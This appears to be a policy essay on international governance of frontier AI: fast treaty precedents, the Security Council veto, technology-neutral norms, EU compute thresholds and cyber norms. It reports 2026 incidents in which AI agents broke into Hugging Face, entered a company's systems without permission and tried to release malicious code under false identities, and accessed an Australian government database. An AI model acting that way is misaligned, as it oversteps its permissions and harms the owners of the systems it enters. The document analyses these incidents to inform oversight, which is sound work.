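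The behaviour of objectors is a second kind of evidence. A state that objects to the wording of a text should accept it once the wording changes. Russia met each concession in Geneva with another objection, which suggests that it did not want negotiations in any form. Iran behaved differently in the cybercrime talks. It tried to remove the safeguards and lost, but did not then insist on a vote against the treaty. Under a consensus rule, its objection would have looked much more serious than it was.

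Disagreement seems to have caused most of the delay on frontier AI so far. The General Assembly has already voted on AI, but a majority vote cannot make the US government consent. A different voting rule could still produce a text several years sooner, most easily one that is useful without the United States, such as a text on help for poorer countries.

The next two years will test whether the consensus rule is causing the delay. Løvold thinks governments serious about autonomous weapons must now negotiate outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States have no veto. If the treaty's supporters do so and finish before the Geneva group does, the consensus rule was holding them back. If they stay in Geneva until 2028, even though they are free to leave, they too must doubt that a treaty without the great powers is worth having.

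## Has international agreement on a dangerous technology ever come quickly?

Governments have reached agreement on a dangerous technology within months several times, and once within ten days. They have done so in both small and large groups, by consensus and by vote.

| Agreement | Forum and decision rule | Time taken | Length | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all of which had to agree | 10 days, 15 to 25 July 1963 | 5 articles | 10 October 1963 |
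| Outer Space Treaty | A UN committee of 28 states, by consensus, then the General Assembly | 6 months, 16 June to 19 December 1966 | 17 articles | 10 October 1967 |
| Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Experts from 62 states, by consensus, then the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 5 months, 26 April to 26 September 1986 | 17 and 19 articles | 27 October 1986 and 26 February 1987 |
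| Resolution 1373, on terrorism | Security Council: nine of 15 votes and no veto | 17 days, 11 to 28 September 2001 | 9 paragraphs | At once |
| Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction | Security Council, same rule | 7 months, 23 September 2003 to 28 April 2004 | 12 paragraphs | At once |

The times start from different events: the opening of the final talks in 1963, the first full drafts in 1966, the disasters of 1986 and 2001, and an American proposal in 2003. Most would be much longer if they started when governments first took up the problem.

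### Ten days in Moscow, after nine years

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened treaty talks in Geneva in October 1958 but could not agree on inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

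The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had by then frightened both leaders and given them a reason to show that they could work together. On 2 July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. That removed the need for inspectors, because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The negotiators also had a draft of a partial ban to start from, which the United States and Britain had put forward the previous August, and they finished in ten days.

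The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and has no verification provisions. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, which the public had wanted most. But most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, mainly underground. States did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

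### Consensus in six months

The Outer Space Treaty suggests that agreement by consensus need not be slow. The UN's committee on outer space had worked without voting since 1962, and in 1966 its 28 members included both superpowers and many of their allies. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft on 16 June. The committee's lawyers met for about four weeks in the summer and one more week in September, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously in December.

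The superpowers settled their differences by trading concessions. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. The Soviet Union had wanted any country that hosted a tracking station for one space power to give the others the same terms, but it settled for a promise to consider their requests equally. Much of the rest came from a declaration of principles that the Assembly had adopted in 1963, so the committee was largely turning agreed text into law.

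The treaty bars states from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and it makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. States may visit one another's bases on the Moon, but the treaty doesn't provide for inspecting satellites, so it offers no way to check whether one carries a nuclear weapon. It also doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that only pass through space.

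The two governments acted without a disaster in space to force them. Both had landed a probe on the Moon in the first half of 1966, and neither knew whose astronauts would get there first. A ban on territorial claims protected whichever of them lost the race. They also gave up little by banning bombs in orbit, because ground-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate.

### Five months after Chernobyl

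The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. In May, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warnings. The governing board of the IAEA, the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, called in government experts. They met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two conventions by consensus.

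They could work that fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information about radioactive releases in 1985. Before Chernobyl, governments were content to leave both as advice. Afterwards, the Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation, and other countries with reactors needed to reassure their voters.

The first convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may spread radiation across a border and could affect their safety. The second sets out how states ask for and give help. Neither sets rules for running a reactor safely, and the first has no numerical threshold, so the state where the accident happens judges whether its neighbours need to know. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. A treaty on reactor safety followed eight years later, and it relies on states reviewing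 one another's reports rather than on inspectors.

### Laws for everyone, from fifteen states

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted only minutes. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures against threats to peace, and required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The Council took much of this from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism that only four states had ratified by the day of the attacks.

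Resolution 1540 applied the method to weapons. President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003, and a few months later the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed that the danger was real. The resolution requires states to outlaw the making or acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by *non-state actors*, such as terrorist groups, and to control related materials. The permanent members worked on the draft among themselves for months, and China got a reference to intercepting shipments removed before the vote.

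The speed had drawbacks. The Council didn't define terrorism in Resolution 1373, so governments could stretch the word to cover their opponents. India complained before the vote on Resolution 1540 that the Council was making law for states that had no seat on it. Both resolutions set up committees that states report to, but neither provides for inspections.

Resolution 1373 also has no end date. To repeal or amend it, the Council would need another vote, and any permanent member could veto the change. The Council could bind every state to rules on AI in an afternoon, and those rules could remain in force for decades after the models they were written for had disappeared. The Council can avoid this by including an expiry date, as it did for the committee that oversees Resolution 1540. It has renewed that committee several times, and Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*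 (2026) reports on a March 2026 briefing about the committee's work.

### What makes speed possible

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described how a "policy window" for government action opens when people recognise a problem, a solution is available and the politics are favourable. The window soon closes. A shock can make people recognise a problem, and sometimes makes the politics favourable, but it seldom produces a workable text. In each of these cases, somebody had written much of the text beforehand, or older treaties had set the standard.

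The leading powers also wanted the result, or at least did not mind it. They kept their right to test underground in 1963 and their missiles in 1966. In 2001 and 2004, the Council legislated against terrorists and smugglers. No permanent member had to give up a weapon it valued. Verification, which had blocked the test ban for years, was missing or minimal in all five cases.

These cases all succeeded, so they show that a shock can lead to quick agreement, but not how often it does. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger shock than Chernobyl, causing about 15 million deaths in its first two years, according to the World Health Organization's estimate. Yet governments started negotiating a pandemic treaty only at the end of 2021 and adopted it in May 2025. They left the most disputed part, on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex. Rich and poor countries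 wanted different things, and the death toll didn't change that. A shock seems to speed up agreement much more where interests already overlap than where they conflict.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Council has already shown that it can discuss AI quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, and the Council met about ten weeks later, on 23 September. As late as 14 September, a French diplomat described the meeting only as likely, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). France held the Council's presidency, which changes every month.

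The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he cited incidents in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude that were not supposed to have internet access had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every such case. On the day of the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

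The Council had discussed AI before, but never at a meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most capable systems. In December 2024 the United States called a ministerial meeting on AI, which the United Nations described as a "signature event" of the American presidency. South Korea presided over a three-hour debate in September 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). That December, only four of the fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

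Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, briefed the Security Council in 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called AI a threat that no member could contain alone, and said developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft.

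France argued that AI was the Security Council's business because it gives more people access to expertise in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council…* (2026) that Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Xinhua reported that he wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

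The United States rejected this. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said that fears about control justified neither a pause nor new global structures. He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, calling concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted a global framework with broad consensus soon. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticized exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick sides, probably referring to Washington. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. This position does differ from the American one, but it has required little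 of China so far. In Xinhua's account of the speech, Fu named no limit that Chinese companies would have to accept, and China could support a strong text knowing that the United States would stop it.

### What the veto allows

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for a procedural decision, such as putting a subject on the agenda, and no member can veto it. This is why France could hold the meeting without US approval. A decision on substance also needs nine votes, but fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. The United States could therefore defeat a resolution requiring independent tests before companies train frontier models, even if the other 14 members supported it.

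The veto makes the Security Council poorly suited to regulating frontier AI. Most of the companies that a resolution would bind are American or Chinese, and either government could veto it. In 2001 and 2004, the permanent members voted for duties that fell mostly on other people. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

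Russia, like the United States, is a possible obstacle. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue between governments must work by consensus. Britain sided with France. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, a group of large economies. No country has a formal veto there, but the group's decisions are not binding.

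A permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining, so the United States would only have to tolerate a text on AI. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 has the best chance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Council that states start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Fu wanted action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues but opposed international bodies setting any framework for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

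Such a resolution might add little, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban terrorists from making biological weapons, with or without AI. It would add more if it required AI developers to test their models and withhold dangerous abilities, but then it would regulate American companies, and a veto would again be a risk. The resolution would also fail to address the problem that brought the Council together, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face.

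### Is AI more like an accident or an arms race?

AI meets some of the conditions for quick agreement, and incident reporting meets them best. All four outside speakers at the Council (Bengio, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue) asked for some form of it. The duty to report would be modest, as it was in 1986, and the two leading powers have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Negotiators could also build on work by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common reporting format in 2025.

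The comparison with Chernobyl fails because AI incidents can be easier to hide. The Soviet Union could not hide a radioactive cloud for more than two days, so it gave up little by promising to report the next one. An AI company can keep quiet about an agent that misbehaves inside its own computers, and a government might prefer it to. Bengio told the Council that the world still needs a common definition of an incident. Delangue made the strongest proposal on disclosure, suggesting that companies should have to share complete records of what their agents did. Companies would probably resist that because the records could reveal trade secrets.

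A quick agreement to limit the building of frontier models is much less likely. The United States opposes such limits, so the leading powers' interests do not align. The obligations would be heavy, and there is no draft that both powers treat as a basis for talks. Compliance would also be hard to check, because training a model produces nothing like the radioactive fallout that other countries can detect after a nuclear test. In 1963, negotiators could leave underground tests out of the test ban and keep the part that each side could verify. A limit on AI would need a similarly verifiable part, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

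The race to the Moon is a slightly more hopeful precedent. The superpowers reached an agreement on outer space while each still feared losing. American and Chinese leaders could come to fear the same about AI, but the US government currently expects to win. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as reminding the Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". Those countries did so when both sides thought an agreement would make them safer.

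### Waiting for the shock

Waiting for a serious accident before acting on AI is a poor plan if the first one could be very large, though some people conclude that governments will act after an accident and that little can happen until then. Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis were useful warnings because the world survived them, but an irreversible disaster might leave much less to negotiate about.

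Suppose warning shocks and irreversible disasters occur at random, at rates of *w* and *c* a year. The chance that a disaster comes before the *k*-th warning is 1 − (*w*/(*w* + *c*))^k. With one warning every two years and one disaster every twenty, the chance is 9 per cent if states act on the first warning and 25 per cent if they act only on the third. These rates are invented, but at any rates the chance rises with each warning that states ignore. The incidents of July 2026 have so far led to a Council meeting and a narrow bilateral deal, so governments may well need more than one warning.

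A shock could also make agreement harder. If an agent built in one country crippled hospitals in another, the victims might suspect an attack, and both governments might put their AI programmes under military secrecy. Even if everyone recognised the disaster as an accident, the United States, the country that matters most, might not join an agreement. Axios (2025) warned that it might stay out of any global agreement on how to deal with such a disaster. A text written in a panic can also have gaps as serious as the missing definition of terrorism in Resolution 1373.

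Still, warnings will probably come, and governments can decide now what to have ready. The experts in Vienna needed less than four weeks to turn two sets of guidelines into two treaties. Governments could ask experts now to draft a convention on reporting AI incidents, and little would be lost even if the United States refused to sign until after an accident.

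## Do norms written as general principles stay valid when the technology changes?

If governments drafted a convention on AI incidents now and signed it after an accident in 2031, it would have to cover machines that did not exist when they wrote it. Lawyers usually advise drafters to define the harm without specifying the technology. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, uses murder as an example. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed machine, so legislatures need not rewrite the law for every new weapon.

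The UN's cyber norms are mostly written as general principles. They refer to information and communications technologies in general, not to particular methods of attack. But most of their wording fits AI agents badly, because the drafters assumed that a government or a person would be behind each attack.

### Three meanings of technology neutrality

A *technology-neutral norm* names a conduct or effect and not a particular technique or device. But people who recommend neutrality use the term in "a number of divergent senses", as Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complains. Three of them matter for AI:

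- *Neutral wording* means that the text mentions no technique.
- *Neutrality between competing techniques* means that the law does not favour one product over its rivals. European telecommunications law uses the term this way, so that the market and not the state decides which technologies succeed, according to Kamecke and Koerber (2008).
- *Neutral effect* means that the law treats comparable technologies alike in practice, including those that engineers invent later.

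A text can be neutral in its wording but not in its effect. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, imagines a law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. A better draft would require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, which is fair to all existing kinds of brake. But if somebody then invented a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off anything it hit, this version would ban it even though it was just as safe.

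The drafters could set a more general goal, requiring everyone to "act so as to preserve human life". That would cover any future vehicle, but it would not tell a manufacturer what to build. Bennett Moses therefore recommends basing the law on the most general goal that still works in practice. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the same trade-off as between a law's durability and legal certainty. He suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically.

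### Who pays for vagueness?

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Legislators settle what a rule requires before people act, while a court settles what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow explains that rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, because drivers, and later judges, have to work out what "reasonable" means.

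Suppose a precise rule takes *R* more days to write than a general standard and saves *v* days each time somebody applies it. The rule saves time overall if people apply it more than *R*/*v* times before it goes out of date. If it takes 400 extra days of negotiation and saves two days of legal work per case, it makes up the time after 200 cases. With 50 cases a year, it would have to last four years. Few technical details of frontier AI stay the same for that long, so the calculation favours standards for AI.

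At the UN, however, a standard may never get a definite meaning. Kaplow assumes that an adjudicator eventually decides the case, but the cyber norms have no adjudicator. A state that suffers an attack has to persuade others that the attacker breached the norm, while the accused state offers its own reading. Vagueness therefore mainly burdens the victim, which has already been harmed, and burdens a powerful offender very little.

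Vague national laws also burden some companies more than others. *Performance standards*, which prescribe a result and leave the method open, can leave companies unsure which technology will comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that this is hardest on small companies, and that some regulators help by listing examples that comply. Small states would have a similar problem with a vague AI norm, since most of them lack the experts to interpret it.

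### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

In June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol against the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". They had in mind the chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas of the First World War. Eleven years later, the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for an insecticide. The Protocol covered it without amendment. When Iraq used mustard gas and tabun against Iran in the 1980s, UN investigators identified both, and in March 1986 the members of the Security Council condemned Iraq for violating the Protocol. Iraq still kept using chemical weapons until 1988.

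Tear gas caused much more argument. The English text has "other" gases, but the equally authoritative French text has *similaires* ("similar"), which could be read as a narrower ban. Britain held in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, and in 1970 that it did not cover CS, a newer type. The United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam and argued that the Protocol banned neither.

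In December 1969 the General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the ban covered any chemical agent with direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. The resolution was only a recommendation, so they could keep their own interpretation. The ban's general wording extended easily to nerve agents, which hardly any government would publicly defend, but it did not settle the dispute over tear gas, which several governments wanted to use.

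The Protocol also had gaps that no interpretation could close. It banned the use of these weapons but not their possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further and ban possession. Their drafters could not ban the materials outright, because vaccine researchers need dangerous microbes and waterworks need chlorine. They used the *general purpose criterion*, which makes a substance illegal unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify keeping a tonne.

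The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". In 1973, a year after it opened for signature, scientists in California showed how to move genes between species of bacteria. States could have argued for years over whether engineered microbes counted, but in 1986 a conference of the parties declared that the convention applied to artificially created agents as well as natural ones.

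The chemical convention has lists of chemicals too, called schedules, but they mainly guide inspections and do not limit the ban. Chlorine is not on any of them, but its use as a weapon in Syria was a breach. The Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 was not listed at the time either, and using it was just as illegal.

Artificial intelligence makes the general purpose criterion more valuable. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. No committee could assess and list chemicals at that rate, but it doesn't have to, because the criterion makes it illegal to produce any of them as weapons.

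The criterion has failed in other ways:

- *Definitions.* The chemical convention defines toxic chemicals by their effect on "humans or animals", which leaves out herbicides that harm only plants.
- *Exceptions.* In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed about whether that covered such drugs. The parties decided only in December 2021, by a vote that Russia opposed, that spraying them as an aerosol is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.
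- *Cheating.* The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention. Its wording clearly covered the programme, but the convention had no inspectors.

A ban based on purpose would also fail to cover accidents involving frontier AI, because an accident has no hostile purpose. A general purpose criterion for AI would cover a government that trained an agent to cut off another country's electricity, but not a company whose agent did so by mistake.

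### The opposite choice: a number

The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, such as multiplications) to train it. A model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. At the chip speed and 30 per cent utilisation given in the technical report *Thomson* (2026), the run would take one modern chip about 470 years, or 10,000 chips 17 days.

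Unlike a general principle, a compute threshold lets a developer work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds for this reason, as an objective measure that lets regulators intervene early. A threshold is also technology-neutral in one respect, since it counts operations on any make of chip. But it assumes that a model's abilities come from the computation used to train it, and this is becoming less true.

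Better training methods are one reason. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match the performance of a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using about 4.4 × 10^23, roughly a twenty-third as many. Developers can also start from an existing model. The makers of Thomson did this and counted 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of their two models, so they placed it well outside the EU's stricter tier.

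*Inference*, the computing a model does when people use it, is a second problem. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons about it at greater length, can outperform one trained with more computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a developer might use 10^24 training operations and heavy inference to get results that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations. The thresholds in the AI Act, President Joe Biden's revoked executive order on AI and Britain's emerging code all leave out inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance, but a regulator can't easily predict how long customers will let a model run.

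Computing power still matters, partly because researchers need it to test more efficient methods (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). The computing-power threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor definition of a dangerous model.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Commission wants it to single out the most advanced models, so it should rise as training runs grow. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. But each year it takes less computing to train a model able to help build a biological weapon. A regulator who wants to catch every such model should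 therefore lower the threshold, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the Act's threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a *delegated act*, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but it doesn't guarantee a timely update, because the Act sets no formula or date for the adjustment. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

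A standard also supplements the number. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using a list of factors set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This combination is better than either part alone, because officials can decide routine cases by the number with little effort and use the standard for exceptions. It depends on having officials who can judge those exceptions. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its powers over frontier models in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts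 Sunday with a 36-person team*.

States would find it harder to agree on one threshold for the whole world. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development internationally. Four of them set thresholds, and their outright bans on training start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range.

### Three cyber norms and one break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without a human directing the individual steps, according to a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The table applies three of the eleven norms of 2015 to the incident.

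| Norm and clause | What the clause assumes | Does it apply to the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| **Territory:** a state should not "knowingly allow" | A government that knows | Not to the break-in itself, unless officials knew of it, but it could apply after a warning |
| "their territory to be used" | An attack with a location | Yes, if the agents ran on computers in that country |
| "for internationally wrongful acts" | A state that has broken its obligations | No, on a strict reading |
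| **Infrastructure:** a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" | A state that attacks, or knowingly helps | No |
| activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure | Intent | No human intended the attack |
| "or otherwise impairs" its use | An effect, and perhaps no intent | Possibly, if a state were responsible and Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure |
| **Supply chain:** states should take "reasonable steps" to keep it secure | A government that can regulate | Yes |
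| and seek to prevent the spread of "malicious" tools | A tool meant for harm | Doubtful, since the agents were general-purpose |

The supply chain norm applies best. Many companies build products from models they download from Hugging Face, so a break-in there could affect users in many countries. Under the norm, governments should take precautions whoever or whatever the intruder might be. Norms that forbid deliberate conduct apply much less well, because in this case there is nobody whose conduct they would forbid.

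The legal scholar David Friedman observes in *Does technology require new law?* that technology can change facts that the law silently assumes. The norms cover any device but depend on the attacker's state of mind, and in 2015 the experts could reasonably assume that somebody had decided to carry out each serious intrusion. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) says that autonomy now strains norms that diplomats wrote for "human-directed conduct".

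The break-in is a slightly unfair test, because the norms concern relations between states and OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States. The Australian government database that an OpenAI agent accessed is a better one. If Australia had told the US government while the agent was still active, US officials could no longer have said that they did not know. Under guidance that the sixth GGE wrote in 2021, a state that is warned in good faith should take reasonable steps to deal with the problem. But US officials could still have relied on the strict reading of "internationally wrongful acts", since no state had broken an obligation.

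The experts may have meant something broader. Elsewhere in the 2015 report, they asked states to stop non-state actors from using their territory to commit "such acts", which makes little sense if only states can commit them. A friendly interpreter could use that passage to extend the norm to companies and their agents, though a hostile one could keep to the strict reading.

An older principle fits the Australian case better. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said no state may knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That wording describes the harm to the victim without specifying whether the attacker is a state, a company or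 a machine. The judges also inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, so a government could not avoid responsibility just by denying it knew. States still disagree about how far this duty extends to cyberspace.

The state's role would be clearer if a military agent exceeded its orders and shut down a foreign hospital. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they disobey instructions, and many of its obligations do not depend on intent. Whether the shutdown violated the infrastructure norm would then depend on whether "intentionally" applies only to damage or also to impairment, and the grammar allows both readings.

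The territory norm would need only a small change in wording. Replacing "internationally wrongful acts" with "acts that seriously harm other states" would make it cover runaway agents as well as criminal gangs, without mentioning AI. But countries that host AI companies would then have a duty to watch over them, and most of that duty would fall on the United States. According to RUSI, proposals for new norms on AI exposed divisions between states at the OEWG. Many of the states that wanted new norms also wanted a binding cyber treaty, which gave the treaty's opponents a reason to resist even a modest change.

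### Does a principle last only because it decides little?

Sceptics reasonably object that "preserve human life" will still be valid in a thousand years only because nobody can use it to decide a case. States also accept vague wording more easily because each expects to interpret it for itself. Russia, for example, accepts that international law applies in cyberspace but interprets this agreement very narrowly. If the sceptics are right, a principle's age is very weak evidence of its value.

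A principle can cover a technology broadly and still make clear what conduct it forbids. The ban on biological weapons is broad, has lasted for more than fifty years and clearly forbids governments to stockpile anthrax for war. But in hard cases somebody has to decide what the principle means, and the result depends heavily on who decides.

Lawmakers had written laws against theft with solid objects in mind, so when people began tapping electric current, courts had to decide whether those laws applied. Germany's highest court refused to treat electricity as a thing that could be stolen, so parliament had to pass a new law in 1900. In the Netherlands, the old law survived because the Supreme Court was willing to extend it to electricity in a similar case in 1921. As Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, explains, the Dutch judges asked what the law was for. They decided that it protected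 people's assets, and that electricity was an asset because people could control it, transfer it and put a value on it.

Bennett Moses reaches a similar conclusion about national law. She thinks drafting techniques alone can't make a statute future-proof, and that lawmakers should look for neutrality in the whole legal system, including the agencies and courts that adapt the rules. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends definitions that describe functions instead of methods, together with guidance or periodic reviews to keep them current.

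Relying on interpretation has drawbacks. A government may have accepted a general text only because it expected a narrow reading, and it can fairly complain if an international body later imposes a broad one. People also need to know in advance what the law forbids, which is why criminal courts hesitate to stretch the meaning of old words. This objection is weaker for a voluntary norm that carries no punishment.

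The Global Mechanism is the obvious body to interpret the cyber norms. EU Cyber Direct counts shared understandings of how existing norms apply to concrete threats among the Mechanism's most plausible early results. Its thematic groups first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and they could discuss runaway agents without reopening the 2015 text. But the Mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block an interpretation it dislikes. The parties to the biological convention agreed easily on an interpretation in 1986 because no government wanted to defend engineered plagues. The parties to the chemical convention disagreed about spraying drugs for law enforcement and settled the question by voting. The Mechanism could probably agree on easy interpretations but not contested ones, and the duties of countries that host AI companies are likely to be contested.

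### Which AI principles would last?

A useful principle for AI should be one that a government could plainly break. It should also cover both accidents and attacks, and make sense for systems that do not exist yet. Some popular proposals fail the first requirement. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Those words will never go out of date, but almost any policy is compatible with them, and no government would admit to wanting unsafe AI.

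The principle of human control over nuclear weapons survives changes in technology much better. A government that let software launch a nuclear missile would plainly break it, whether the software was a simple program or a superintelligence. It is harder to say what counts as "control". A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's summary of the evidence still gives the order, but may have little real choice. States would need to specify what information and how much time a person must have, and revise those requirements as the systems improve.

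A ban on using AI to make biological or chemical weapons would stay valid for the same reason as the general purpose criterion but, like the criterion, it would not cover accidents. The proposed ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human permission may become outdated, because agents already work in large groups and companies may soon let them routinely start extra copies. The ban will stop almost nothing if a general permission in the settings is enough, and it will forbid a lot of harmless work if a person has to approve each copy.

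The best candidate for a lasting norm is a duty of care on the country where an AI system is developed or run. Its government would have to take reasonable steps to prevent the system from entering or disrupting computers in other countries without permission, to stop it on learning of an intrusion, and to warn the victims. This duty would have applied to the agent in the Australian database, whatever anyone at OpenAI intended, and it would apply to systems that work nothing like today's agents. "Reasonable steps" is vague, but experts could attach a list of current good practice, including a computing threshold for deciding which companies to inspect first, and replace the list as often as necessary. Even if countries had not agreed on who should interpret the phrase, a government that ignored a warning for a month would find it hard to claim that it had taken reasonable steps.

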